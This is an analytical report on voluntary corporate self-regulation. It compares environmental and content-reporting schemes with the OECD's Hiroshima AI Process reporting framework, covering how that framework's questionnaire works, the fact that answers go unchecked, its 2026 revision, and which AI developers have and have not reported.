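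Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean air law, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility was in breach of air pollution rules. Regulators decide when a facility is in breach, so the result did not depend on what companies said about themselves.

They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year. The unadjusted difference was about four days a year, with certified facilities in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from statistical adjustments for the kinds of facility that sought certification.

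The comparison needed adjusting because facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those that had always or never obeyed the rules, and so were facilities that received more inspections. Potoski and Prakash estimated each facility's chance of joining from its size, location, past record and other characteristics, then used this estimate to correct the comparison. The correction relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its legal compliance only by making it more likely to seek a certificate. They defend this on the grounds that American air rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork, not amounts of pollution. But a heavy polluter may have more equipment to maintain and more paperwork to complete, which would give it more chances to break the rules whether or not it sought a certificate.

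They report that their results do not depend on this assumption, and that certified facilities also did better under simpler methods. But they had no data on which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, so some of the effect attributed to ISO 14001 may come from those programmes. They also counted a facility as certified if it joined by the end of 2001, so some had certificates for only part of the measurement period.

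*The Voluntary Environmentalists*, a later work by Prakash and Potoski, supports the result on a broader measure, finding that members of ISO 14001 also pollute less on average. Other research is mixed. Berliner and Prakash mention a study of British sites that found no improvement in regulatory performance, and an American study that found some evidence that the standard did not affect environmental performance.

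Potoski and Prakash suggest that the management system catches breaches caused by ignorance, while the audits discourage deliberate ones. They present this as a conjecture because they could not separate the two effects. The explanation is plausible, since regulators and managers they interviewed repeatedly mentioned the audits as a safeguard. If the audits did help, they did so even though ISO 14001 had no obvious way to punish members that broke its rules.

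### The OECD's reporting scheme on terrorist content

The OECD's voluntary scheme for online platforms is the closest in form to the Hiroshima reporting framework. It grew out of the 2019 Christchurch attack, in which a gunman murdered 51 people in New Zealand and livestreamed the killings. In 2020, the OECD found that only five of the 50 most popular online services published reports on how they dealt with terrorist and violent extremist content. Those five reported such different information that nobody could compare them, according to a May 2021 OECD statement published by Scoop, *OECD Joins Christchurch Call To Action*. The OECD was already working on a standard template.

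The OECD launched the resulting Voluntary Transparency Reporting Framework on 3 May 2022, after two years of work and consultation with more than 100 experts on extremism, platforms and human rights. All OECD member countries supported it. Companies answer a questionnaire on 12 main topics about their policies and actions, using a public website where anyone can read the answers. The OECD (2022) wanted services of any size to be able to answer, and described the questionnaire as a baseline to which it would later add harder questions for companies that wanted to report more.

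Governments had begun to write their own reporting rules, each with different requirements. A common format was meant partly to save companies trouble and might have prevented this fragmentation, but it does not seem to have done so at first. Later in 2022, the OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online 2022* (2022) warned that the fragmentation was getting worse as more countries brought in rules.

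There seems to be no public count of how many platforms have submitted the questionnaire, or how many did so more than once. The OECD has instead counted services that publish any kind of report on terrorist content, including reports on their own websites. From 2022 it also counted reports by the 50 services that terrorists and violent extremists use most. *Transparency Reporting on Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online 2022* (Llanos, 2022) gives the figures up to that year, and the fourth edition of the OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online* gives those for 2023.

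| Year of the OECD's count | Reporting among the 50 most popular services | Reporting among the 50 services extremists use most |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | Not counted |
| 2021 | 11 | Not counted |
| 2022 | 15 | 8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 6 |

The number of popular services with reports more than tripled in three years, but much of the increase came before the OECD's website opened. The rise from 15 to 17 was the slowest since the counts began. The scheme may have encouraged some companies to report, or to report more clearly, but these figures do not show that it did. New laws could equally explain the later increase. The drop from eight to six among the services that extremists use most may partly reflect changes in which services were on the list.

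Six of the eight that reported in 2022 were also among the most popular services. Of the 39 less popular ones, only Mega, an encrypted storage and chat service, and Justpaste.it, a text-sharing site that one person runs, published reports. Llanos concludes from these cases that neither encryption nor small size makes reporting impossible. Many of the other 37 were run by extremists or their sympathisers, who had no intention of cooperating. Thirteen of the 50 did not prohibit terrorist content.

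Voluntary reporting on terrorist content therefore attracted a different kind of company than Responsible Care, which the more polluting companies tended to join. Membership in a trade association's program gave those companies some protection, but a platform that welcomes terrorist content gains little from reporting on it in detail. As a result, readers learn most about the companies that already make an effort. Even those companies have reasons to disclose less. Llanos notes that collecting the figures takes time and that a company's admission of error can be used against it in court or in the press.

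Governments can get answers from reluctant companies by making reporting compulsory. In March 2024, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices requiring Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit to report what they were doing about terrorist material. The regulator's summary of their answers, described in Open Forum's *eSafety in Australia*, identified both shortfalls and good practice. Under the OECD's scheme, by contrast, companies decide whether to take part.

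The OECD said in 2022 that it might extend the scheme to other subjects, naming child sexual abuse material, disinformation, gender-based violence, bullying and fraud, but not AI. Despite the resemblance, no published document shows that the people who designed the Hiroshima questionnaire used the earlier one. Some of them very probably knew of it, but this is inferred from the fact that both projects belonged to the OECD's work on digital policy.

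### What the 10,000 largest listed companies disclose

On 30 June 2026, the OECD published its first *Responsible Business Outlook*, timed for the fiftieth anniversary of the MNE Guidelines. It covers the world's 10,000 largest listed companies and uses only information they have made public. The OECD's figures show that practice lags behind policy.

| What companies disclose | Share of companies |
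|---|---|
| Policies and management systems for responsible conduct | 69% |
| Environmental or social criteria for choosing suppliers | 50% |
| Training or other work with suppliers on these issues | 25% |
| Evaluation of the risks that suppliers pose | Under 20% |
| Social policies built into purchasing practices | 7% |
| Improvements in health and safety at suppliers' workplaces | 3% |

The last few rows show that more companies say they train their suppliers than say they evaluate which ones are risky, although under the MNE Guidelines a company should find its most serious problems first. Only 7% connect their social policies to purchasing, where a large customer has the most influence.

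Companies most often make commitments on corruption and greenhouse gas emissions. Fewer than half commit to freedom of association, and a quarter commit to protecting biodiversity. About 36% have a commitment covering all the social topics, emissions and corruption. European companies make such commitments most often and Chinese companies least often.

These figures measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. Safety may have improved at the suppliers of many companies that did not mention it, and a company can report training that achieved nothing. The *Outlook*'s data also cannot separate the effect of voluntary standards from that of law, because 84% of OECD countries now have laws on due diligence, sustainability reporting or related matters, and some companies wrote their policies to comply with them. Few companies report results, even with these laws and fifty years of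 voluntary guidelines.

### What separates the schemes that worked

| Scheme | Outside check | Penalty | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | None required | Expulsion, never used | Members cut toxic emissions no faster than others |
| UN Global Compact, 2000–2010 | None | Expulsion for not reporting | Members gained both strengths and concerns |
| ISO 14001, 2000–2001 | Yearly audits of certified sites | No clear penalty | Certified sites spent somewhat less time in breach of air rules |
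| OECD terrorist-content scheme | None | None | No study of its effects |

Outside checks are the clearest difference between the ISO standard and the two schemes with disappointing results. But three schemes are too few to prove that the checks explain the results, especially as the schemes differ in other ways and the researchers measured different outcomes: compliance with air pollution rules, reductions in pollution, and respect for human rights.

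Responsible Care provides a better test because the programme operated both with and without outside checks. In 2002, when the local press reported the findings on emissions, the industry replied that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 it introduced outside monitoring for Responsible Care itself. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), cited by Berliner and Prakash, found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. The management system changed in the same period, so outside monitoring may not explain all of the improvement, but this is the most direct evidence that it makes a difference.

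King believes the research helped bring about the reform. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he names three features of programmes that work: pressure on members from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, an impartial judge of compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. In the 1990s, Responsible Care, which public anger had created, held plenty of meetings but had no impartial judge of compliance.

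American nuclear operators had all three. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backs the inspections by their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They conclude that voluntary schemes may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and informed enough to recognise poor performance. These could be regulators, private certifiers, journalists or campaign groups.

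Berliner and Prakash warn that few companies will join a programme if its standard is too high, and that monitoring is expensive and brings diminishing returns. The Global Compact's founders chose easy entry for these reasons, but the case for their choice is weaker because companies did not improve after joining. A possible compromise is to start with an easy scheme and tighten it once companies have joined. The chemical industry did this, but it took 16 years and a good deal of public criticism.

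Outsiders also need information from outside the scheme. The chemical industry's critics could compare members with non-members because the law made both report their emissions in the same units. Potoski and Prakash had government records of which facilities had broken the rules. No comparable public register shows how much harm each AI developer's systems cause, so researchers would struggle to repeat either study for the Hiroshima Code, even if enough organisations reported.

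## How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

Without independent records of harm, outsiders have to judge an AI developer under the Hiroshima Code mainly by what the developer reports. Those reports depend on what the OECD asks and what it accepts as an answer. AI companies helped draft the 39 questions in the first version of the OECD's questionnaire. Version 2.0, launched in May 2026, has better questions, but as with the first version, nobody checks whether the answers are true.

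### The drafting group and the pilot

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring the Code, and G7 leaders backed a reporting framework at the Apulia summit that June. The OECD prepared the questions with a task force of 17 organisations, which it lists in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Fourteen are companies or parts of companies, including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, count as two of the fourteen. The other three are a German AI research centre, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, and the nonprofit SaferAI. The list includes no trade union, consumer group or human rights organisation.

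Developers know what information they hold, and they are more likely to answer questions they helped to write. They also had an interest in questions that would be easy to answer. There is no published record of what each task force member asked for, so outsiders cannot tell how much that interest affected the result.

Between July and 6 September 2024, the OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations in ten countries. No organisations from France or Italy took part, although both are in the G7 and Italy held its presidency. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consultancies that audit AI systems. The G7 kept their answers confidential so that participants would speak freely, but the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises the changes they requested. The last column of the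 table compares these requests with the version that opened in 2025.

| Request | Organisations | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | Some repetition remained |
| Allow bullet points and links | 13 | Companies could use links |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | No page limits or examples of good answers |
| Explain terms such as "unreasonable risks" | 9 | No definitions in the questionnaire |
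| Match other voluntary schemes | 6 | The G7 planned a comparison of existing schemes |
| Explain how the OECD would use and share the answers | 6 | The OECD publishes them in full |

The OECD's first question asks each organisation how it defines or classifies "unreasonable risks", a term the OECD does not define itself. The answers may show how companies think about these risks, but they are hard to compare if each company uses its own definition.

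The OECD publishes every report in full, under the name of the organisation that submitted it. Some participants had asked for a choice between full disclosure and aggregate results only, which the G7 did not grant, and four were worried about revealing confidential information.

The framework opened on 7 February 2025. According to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, thirteen companies, all American or Japanese, had already pledged to report. The first deadline was 15 April.

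### Submitting a report

To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that works with the OECD), or in a country that adheres to the OECD AI Principles. China is in none of these groups, so developers based there cannot report.

The organisation fills in an online form and confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. This takes about three to four hours, according to the OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), though the time depends on how easily staff can find the information. Getting an ISO 14001 certificate, which requires an outside audit, takes far more work.

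Preparing a report can take much longer than filling in the form. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)*, advise companies to appoint a coordinator, collect existing documents, consult the departments concerned and obtain management's approval. The Japanese telecommunications company KDDI started more quickly by giving the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff then checked the drafts. This saved time and avoided leaks of confidential information, but a report written from public sources adds little beyond a common format to what a company has already published.

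Under the rules for the first version, OECD staff checked that the organisation was in an eligible country, that it had answered every question, and that its links worked. They could ask for unpublished supporting information, but the OECD ruled out assessing the substance of submissions, so it is unclear how they would have used it.

In its current disclaimer, the OECD states more bluntly that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit before publishing it. Each organisation is solely responsible for the accuracy of its report and for leaving out anything confidential.

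### The Hiroshima brand

Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire can appear under the HAIP Brand, a listing on the OECD's website with their names, logos and reports. The OECD says the brand is not an endorsement of an organisation's practices or AI systems, or a certification that it complies with the Code.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand's page if it is not in an eligible country, has not reported for more than a year, has ignored a request for further information, or has either knowingly filed an inaccurate report or not acted as its report described. The last ground would be a real penalty, since it would hold a company to its own description of its practices. But the rules do not specify who would investigate or how an outsider could report a mismatch to the OECD. National Contact Points (NCPs), by contrast, have a procedure for receiving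 complaints. Without such a procedure, the penalty may go unused, as expulsion did in the early years of Responsible Care.

The annual reporting requirement is easier to enforce because the OECD only has to check dates. Ema and colleagues explain that the OECD reminds organisations whose reports are more than a year old and may remove them if they do nothing. At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list still included spring 2025 reports from AI21, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, but no newer ones from these companies. Keeping old reports available makes sense, and the list shows their dates. Ema and colleagues had complained that each new report replaced the previous one, which made changes hard to follow. The list now shows many companies' 2025 and 2026 reports together.

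### How the questions match the Code

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had seven sections. Each heading named the actions of the Code that its section was meant to cover.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Managing risks and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
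| 3. Transparency reports on advanced systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Governance and incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Labelling AI-generated content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research on safety and risks to society | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Benefits for people and the world | 4 | 9 |

All eleven actions appear in at least one section. Technical standards (action 10) appear in five, while public transparency reports (action 3), research (action 8) and global challenges (action 9) each appear in one.

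However, the questionnaire omits much of the Code's detail. None of its 39 questions mentions AI systems that help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or models that copy themselves, although all three are among the risks listed in action 1. The questions also leave out the Code's request for traceable datasets, processes and decisions. Four questions ask about education, sustainable development and other benefits of AI.

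The OECD also did not ask which systems a report covers, so a company could describe careful testing of its main model and let readers assume it treats its other models the same way. Like the Code, the questionnaire leaves out any means of redress for people harmed by an AI system.

### How much an answer has to contain

In section 1, the OECD asks organisations to describe how they test whether a model or system is fit to move beyond the development stage. In a good answer, a company might explain that it tests each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, that two outside groups repeat the tests, and that a named committee can stop the release. The company might add that the committee delayed a model last year until engineers fixed a problem. A reader could compare this answer with other companies' answers and ask the outside groups whether it was true.

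Anthropic (2025) answered the question with one sentence referring readers to a section of its Transparency Hub. The hub may contain a lot of information, and linking to it saves the company from writing everything twice. But Anthropic can change its website at any time, so its report does not preserve an account of how it tested models in April 2025. Another question in the same section, on whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks, required only a yes or no, and Anthropic answered "Yes".

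Section 4 includes a question on whether an organisation shares information about incidents "as appropriate" with "relevant other stakeholders", how it does so, and whether it also reports incidents publicly. A thorough company would explain what it counts as an incident, whom it informs and how quickly, and how many incidents it reported in the past year. A company with less to say could repeat the question's wording, writing that it shares information with relevant stakeholders as appropriate, and its answer would still pass the OECD's check for completeness.

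A company may answer "not yet implemented" for a measure it has not taken. Ema and colleagues recommend this wording, along with a short explanation and a timetable. They are right that an honest admission is better and more informative than a vague yes. Anthropic again referred readers to its hub, but it also disclosed, in a statement outsiders can check, that it had signed an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

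*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the vagueness to the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something without asking exactly what it does. It suggests more specific questions, such as how a company ranks its risks, whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams, who can make decisions in a high-risk situation and whether the board oversees the process. With so much left open, reports answering the same 39 questions ranged from nine to 60 pages.

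### What the OECD and business want from the framework

When it announced the pilot, the OECD (2024) said that a common format would make information easier to compare, help good practices spread and simplify reporting for organisations that operate in several countries. At the framework's launch, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann spoke of "ultimately building trust in AI systems". Comparison and trust both require informative answers, but a common format can simplify reporting even if the answers reveal little.

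Companies have mostly supported the framework. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), issued the day before the first deadline, calls it a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance of AI. The organisation welcomed a common format that could make companies' safety measures comparable. It also stressed that reporting was voluntary and hoped for compatible rules across countries. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce has argued that the framework can reduce fragmentation between national approaches.

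Readers can compare companies only if the companies answer the same questions in similar detail, so giving companies discretion over their answers makes comparison harder. Some companies also dislike being compared. Bogen and colleagues mention that participants in a University of Tokyo study objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports. Several participants quoted in the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* thought that people should celebrate even a modest report rather than penalise it.

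Criticism of the first companies to report may discourage others from reporting. But a company that writes 60 careful pages and one that writes nine vague ones can both appear under the same brand, a problem economists identified in Responsible Care. Praising companies regardless of what their reports contain makes this problem worse.

### The changes in version 2.0

The OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, according to the OECD (2026). The revised questionnaire keeps the seven sections but now distinguishes three roles. Model developers design and train AI models. Application developers build products that include a model, and deployers put those products to use. An organisation can select more than one role, and symbols beside each question mark the roles it is meant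 for.

Six months earlier, Microsoft had proposed almost the same division in the handbook by Ema and colleagues. Bogen and colleagues had also recommended separate guidance for different roles. The OECD says it drew on feedback and the pilot, but it does not attribute this change to anyone in particular.

Many questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation. On testing, for instance, an organisation can tick internal red-teaming, independent external red-teaming, or both, and indicate whether a national AI safety institute took part. It must then explain who has the authority to decide whether to release a model or system, what evidence they need, who must approve the release and which safeguards must be in place. A company would find it harder to answer this question with a general statement about its commitment to testing.

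The treatment of severe risks has improved too. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* mentions thresholds for dangerous capabilities, levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. Its examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Organisations must explain at what point they would consider a severe risk unreasonable. A note refers them to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some pilot participants had wanted the first version to match these commitments. Organisations without formal thresholds can describe their general policies instead. They "may also" give examples of situations in which their systems could pose an unreasonable risk, but this remains optional.

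The first version of the framework did not cover AI agents, which are systems that can use tools and carry out several steps without a person directing each one. Organisations can now report how they identify the risks of agents and monitor interactions between them. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 20 of the 26 second-round organisations that build or deploy agents reported specific practices for identifying these risks. Eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, rather than only the model.

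Another addition is fields for the tools and metrics an organisation uses, which connect to the OECD's existing online catalogue. Organisations can also suggest new entries. A small firm that does not know how to test for bias could look up what larger companies use. The fields are less helpful for judging those larger companies, because a developer can name a benchmark without giving its model's score.

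One question lists the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* among the standards an organisation may use or help to develop. This is a documented but weak link to the MNE Guidelines, because a company can tick the box without explaining how it carries out due diligence, and ticking it creates no new way to complain.

Tick-boxes also have a weakness, because whoever writes the options decides what counts as good practice. The OECD's list of safeguards for the lawful use of training data includes "transformative" preparation of data and training that makes "non-consumptive use" of it. These terms come from arguments about whether American copyright law permits such copying. A company that ticks these options states a legal position but doesn't show that it protects anyone's copyright.

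### Does version 2.0 turn away from the most capable models?

The new version fixes much of what was wrong with the first questionnaire. Organisations know which role they are answering in, readers can count how many report a given practice, and developers of advanced models face more specific questions about dangerous capabilities and release decisions. The new version does less to address two other recommendations from Bogen and colleagues, which were to include quantitative measurements and to state whether anyone had independently audited parts of a report. The questions on identifying risks cover the metrics a company uses but do not require results. They also cover outside testing of AI systems, which is useful but does not confirm what the company writes about its other practices.

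It is harder to say whom the framework is for. In April 2025 Business at OECD described it as aimed specifically at developers of the most advanced systems. By May 2026 the OECD wanted to extend it "beyond large model developers", particularly to small and medium-sized firms. Its Deputy Secretary-General, Yasushi Masaki, said that sharing practices would contribute to "the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes". Wider adoption is a legitimate aim, but it is different from reducing the dangers of advanced AI, which is the main concern of the Code's first action.

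One good reason to include more organisations is that a hospital or bank can cause harm by using a safe model badly. The OECD's due diligence guidance also already covers companies that merely use AI. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a framework for them alone would attract few reports. Small firms had also found many of the original questions irrelevant. The change partly reflected the first round, in which a South Korean preparatory school and several tiny consultancies had reported.

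The questionnaire now focuses more on the dangers of the most capable models, even though the OECD has invited more organisations that do not build them. The greater risk lies in how people use the answers, because a count of all reports gives OpenAI the same weight as RATP, the operator of the Paris metro. A high percentage for some safety practice may therefore reveal little about the few companies whose models could help someone make a weapon. The form now records each organisation's role, so the OECD could publish separate figures for model developers.

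## Which organisations have reported, and why

By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had reported at least once on how they follow the Hiroshima Code. Sixteen, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had reported in both rounds. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI had never reported, nor had any Chinese developer. Companies give many different reasons for reporting, but there is little evidence yet that it brings them customers or investment.

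### Reports by country and type of organisation

The first-round reports came in over most of 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* named 19 organisations in April, one more followed in May, and another five reported between October and December. In the second round, the OECD published 31 reports together on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. These figures come from the OECD's public list.

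| Country | First round | Second round | Organisations in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| United States | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 35 | 16 |

No organisation has reported from Italy or the United Kingdom, although both are in the G7. Italy held the presidency while the OECD was developing the framework, and two Italian companies, iGenius and Leonardo, sat on the task force that helped shape it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company reports from the United States.

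Sorting the organisations by type is less exact because several of the Japanese technology groups, such as NTT and NEC, also train their own language models.

| Type of organisation | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell their own general-purpose language models worldwide | 6 | 5 |
| Telecommunications, electronics, IT services and e-commerce groups | 10 | 8 |
| Others, from Salesforce to a preparatory school | 9 | 22 |

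In the first row, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both rounds, Amazon and the Israeli company AI21 only in the first, and the Canadian company Cohere only in the second. All the growth was in the third row, where the newcomers include Jus Mundi, which makes legal research software, the Japanese health technology company Ubie, and Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers. The OECD wanted more organisations of this kind, so the new version has succeeded by that standard, but leading model developers submitted one fewer report even though the total rose by ten.

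### Pledges without reports

When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it and asked for reports by 1 September. At the end of November, 35 of them were still missing from the public list, including Amazon, Mistral AI, the IT company Capgemini, the online retailer Zalando and H Company, a French developer of AI agents. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT reported without having pledged.

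Some of the missing organisations may just be late, since they can still report in time for the OECD's next full analysis. Many are small firms that may have underestimated how much work reporting takes.

That excuse is weaker for companies that already had a report to update. Nine organisations from the first round had not reported again by the end of November, although five had pledged to: ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank. ABEJA and Amazon had first reported in the autumn of 2025, so their annual updates were only a few weeks late. Preferred Networks and SoftBank were more than seven months late. The four that had not pledged were AI21, Milestone, West Lake and TELUS Digital, whose parent company TELUS did report again.

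The OECD named companies on its website as soon as they pledged to report, and the rules set no penalty for breaking the pledge. The list is therefore a poor guide to which companies will report.

### The leading developers that have never reported

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine developers on their safety practices. One of its 37 indicators is whether the company has reported under the Hiroshima framework. It found that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had done so. The other six, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, were still not on the OECD's list at the end of November.

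According to the index, the three Chinese companies have not reported because they are not based in a G7 country. The actual rule also admits organisations from some countries outside the G7, and ones from India, Israel and Romania have reported, but it does exclude China. The OECD therefore cannot accept answers from Z.ai, although at least this Chinese developer is willing to answer outsiders' questions, having responded to the Future of Life Institute's own survey about its safety practices.

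The rule also excludes organisations from some countries that support the Hiroshima process. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues counted 13 such countries in the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand. Thailand is helping to run this year's workshops on the framework.

Meta and xAI, which are American, and Mistral, which is French, were all eligible to report but have not. Meta and Mistral must have known about the framework, because both were on the task force. All three companies signed the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, xAI signed one chapter of it, and Meta declined, but Meta did answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The companies evidently decide on each voluntary scheme separately, and their reasons for not taking part in this one are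 unknown.

The three developers that reported also have the three highest overall grades in the index, from C to C+. Meta received a D+, while xAI and Mistral failed. The OECD's scheme on terrorist content also drew the better performers, whereas the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme tended to attract the heavier polluters. The link between grades and reporting is partly circular, because the index rewards companies for publishing information and counts the Hiroshima report itself, but that report is only one of 37 indicators and cannot account for the whole gap. If the pattern holds, the framework will provide the least information about the developers whose practices most worry outside experts.

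Members of the Partners' Community, the group of organisations that support the process, have been more likely to report than members of the task force that drafted the questions. Most of the companies on the October 2025 list in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) reported in the first round. Of the others, Adobe, Box Japan, Oracle Japan and Palo Alto Networks have never reported. Fewer than half of the task force's 17 members reported in that round, according to Bogen and colleagues. A few, such as the nonprofit SaferAI, had little reason to report, but Databricks, which sells software for building AI systems, has not reported either.

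### What reporters told researchers in Tokyo

The best evidence on companies' motives comes from *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). In April and May 2025, the researchers interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly those who had drafted their organisation's answers, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviewees spoke for themselves and not officially for their employers, and the researchers kept their remarks anonymous.

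They had written for five different audiences.

| Audience | What companies hoped to gain |
|---|---|
| International bodies such as the G7 and OECD | Visibility, and alignment with international norms |
| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence on future rules |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clearer contracts and responsibility for risks |
| The public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a better image |
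| The company's own staff | A shared understanding of AI governance |

These differences help explain why the reports are so uneven. A company writing for its customers' engineers will describe its testing procedures in technical terms, while one writing for students will explain basic concepts with familiar examples. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation state its intended audience at the start of its report. They advised against different questionnaires for different audiences, which would have made the reports even harder to compare.

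Many interviewees valued preparing the report as well as the published result, because it made departments talk to one another. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* describes examples that companies gave at a public event in November 2025. ABEJA's representative, who had handled AI governance there alone since 2020, said the harder questions had shown him things he had overlooked. Rakuten discovered that it could adapt many of its existing IT controls to AI. At Fujitsu, one employee had to reconcile the priorities of the research, ethics, quality and security departments and the overseas offices.

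These benefits are plausible, and a company could gain them even if no outsider read its report. But the examples are mostly about coordination and taking stock, rather than changes to how a company tests its AI systems or decides to release them. The speakers also had only one minute each, at an event meant to encourage other companies to report.

The interview study has similar limits. All 11 companies interviewed were large, and the researchers could not arrange interviews with the other eight organisations, which included Anthropic and all the smallest reporters. They interviewed no one who had decided against reporting. Ema also helps to recruit participants, and ABEJA named her invitation as a key reason for taking part. The study is therefore good evidence of what willing companies like about the framework, but it provides little evidence of what would persuade Meta to report.

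### The dispute over ranking

On 3 June 2025, most of the interviewees met officials and academics at the University of Tokyo. Ema and colleagues showed them criteria for evaluating the reports and a sample ranking, and some attendees objected strongly. Because of the meeting's confidentiality rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the objections came from companies, officials or both.

Ema and colleagues largely accepted the objections. They argue that simple scores could discourage organisations from taking part in a voluntary scheme, and that fair evaluation must allow for differences between industries and cultures. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people start trying to improve their score on it. If a ranking gave a point for every outside test a report mentioned, companies would mention more tests, including trivial ones, and readers would learn less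 from the score. They would rather give organisations credit for openness when they report, and leave audits to separate schemes.

Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with better practices than its competitors has less reason to report if readers cannot compare reports and see the difference. They add that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. Comparability was one of the framework's stated purposes from the start, so companies that joined had reason to expect it.

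The objection to a single score was persuasive in 2025 because the questions were vague and the companies answering them had different roles and readers. A ranking would probably have rewarded length and polish. The objection is much weaker against comparing particular answers from similar organisations, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release and who could block the release. The roles and tick-boxes in version 2.0 now let readers make such comparisons without a score. Differences in industry and culture are also a weak reason not to compare the leading model developers, which sell similar products to the same customers.

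The *AI Safety Index* is a small test of both positions, since it already ranks developers partly on their Hiroshima reporting. Its previous edition, in winter 2025, used the same indicator, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported again afterwards. Ranking did not stop them from reporting, though companies at the top of a table have little reason to withdraw. It has not led Meta or xAI to start reporting either.

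The Future of Life Institute also treats all submissions alike, marking each of the three companies' reports as substantive even though Anthropic's first report was ten pages long and Google's and OpenAI's were about three times as long. This is close to the credit for openness that Ema and colleagues recommend, and it gives a company no reason to improve its next report.

### What could bring in more developers

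The framework's brand is the incentive the OECD controls most directly, but the brand is not well known. Interviewees in Tokyo said that even their own colleagues did not understand why the framework mattered. About half of the 110 respondents to a survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The survey recruited people through LinkedIn and specialist mailing lists, so awareness among the general public is presumably lower. Ema and colleagues suggested a logo for participants and a yearly summit in Hiroshima. Either might help with publicity, but a logo open to any organisation that reports would have the same weakness as the brand.

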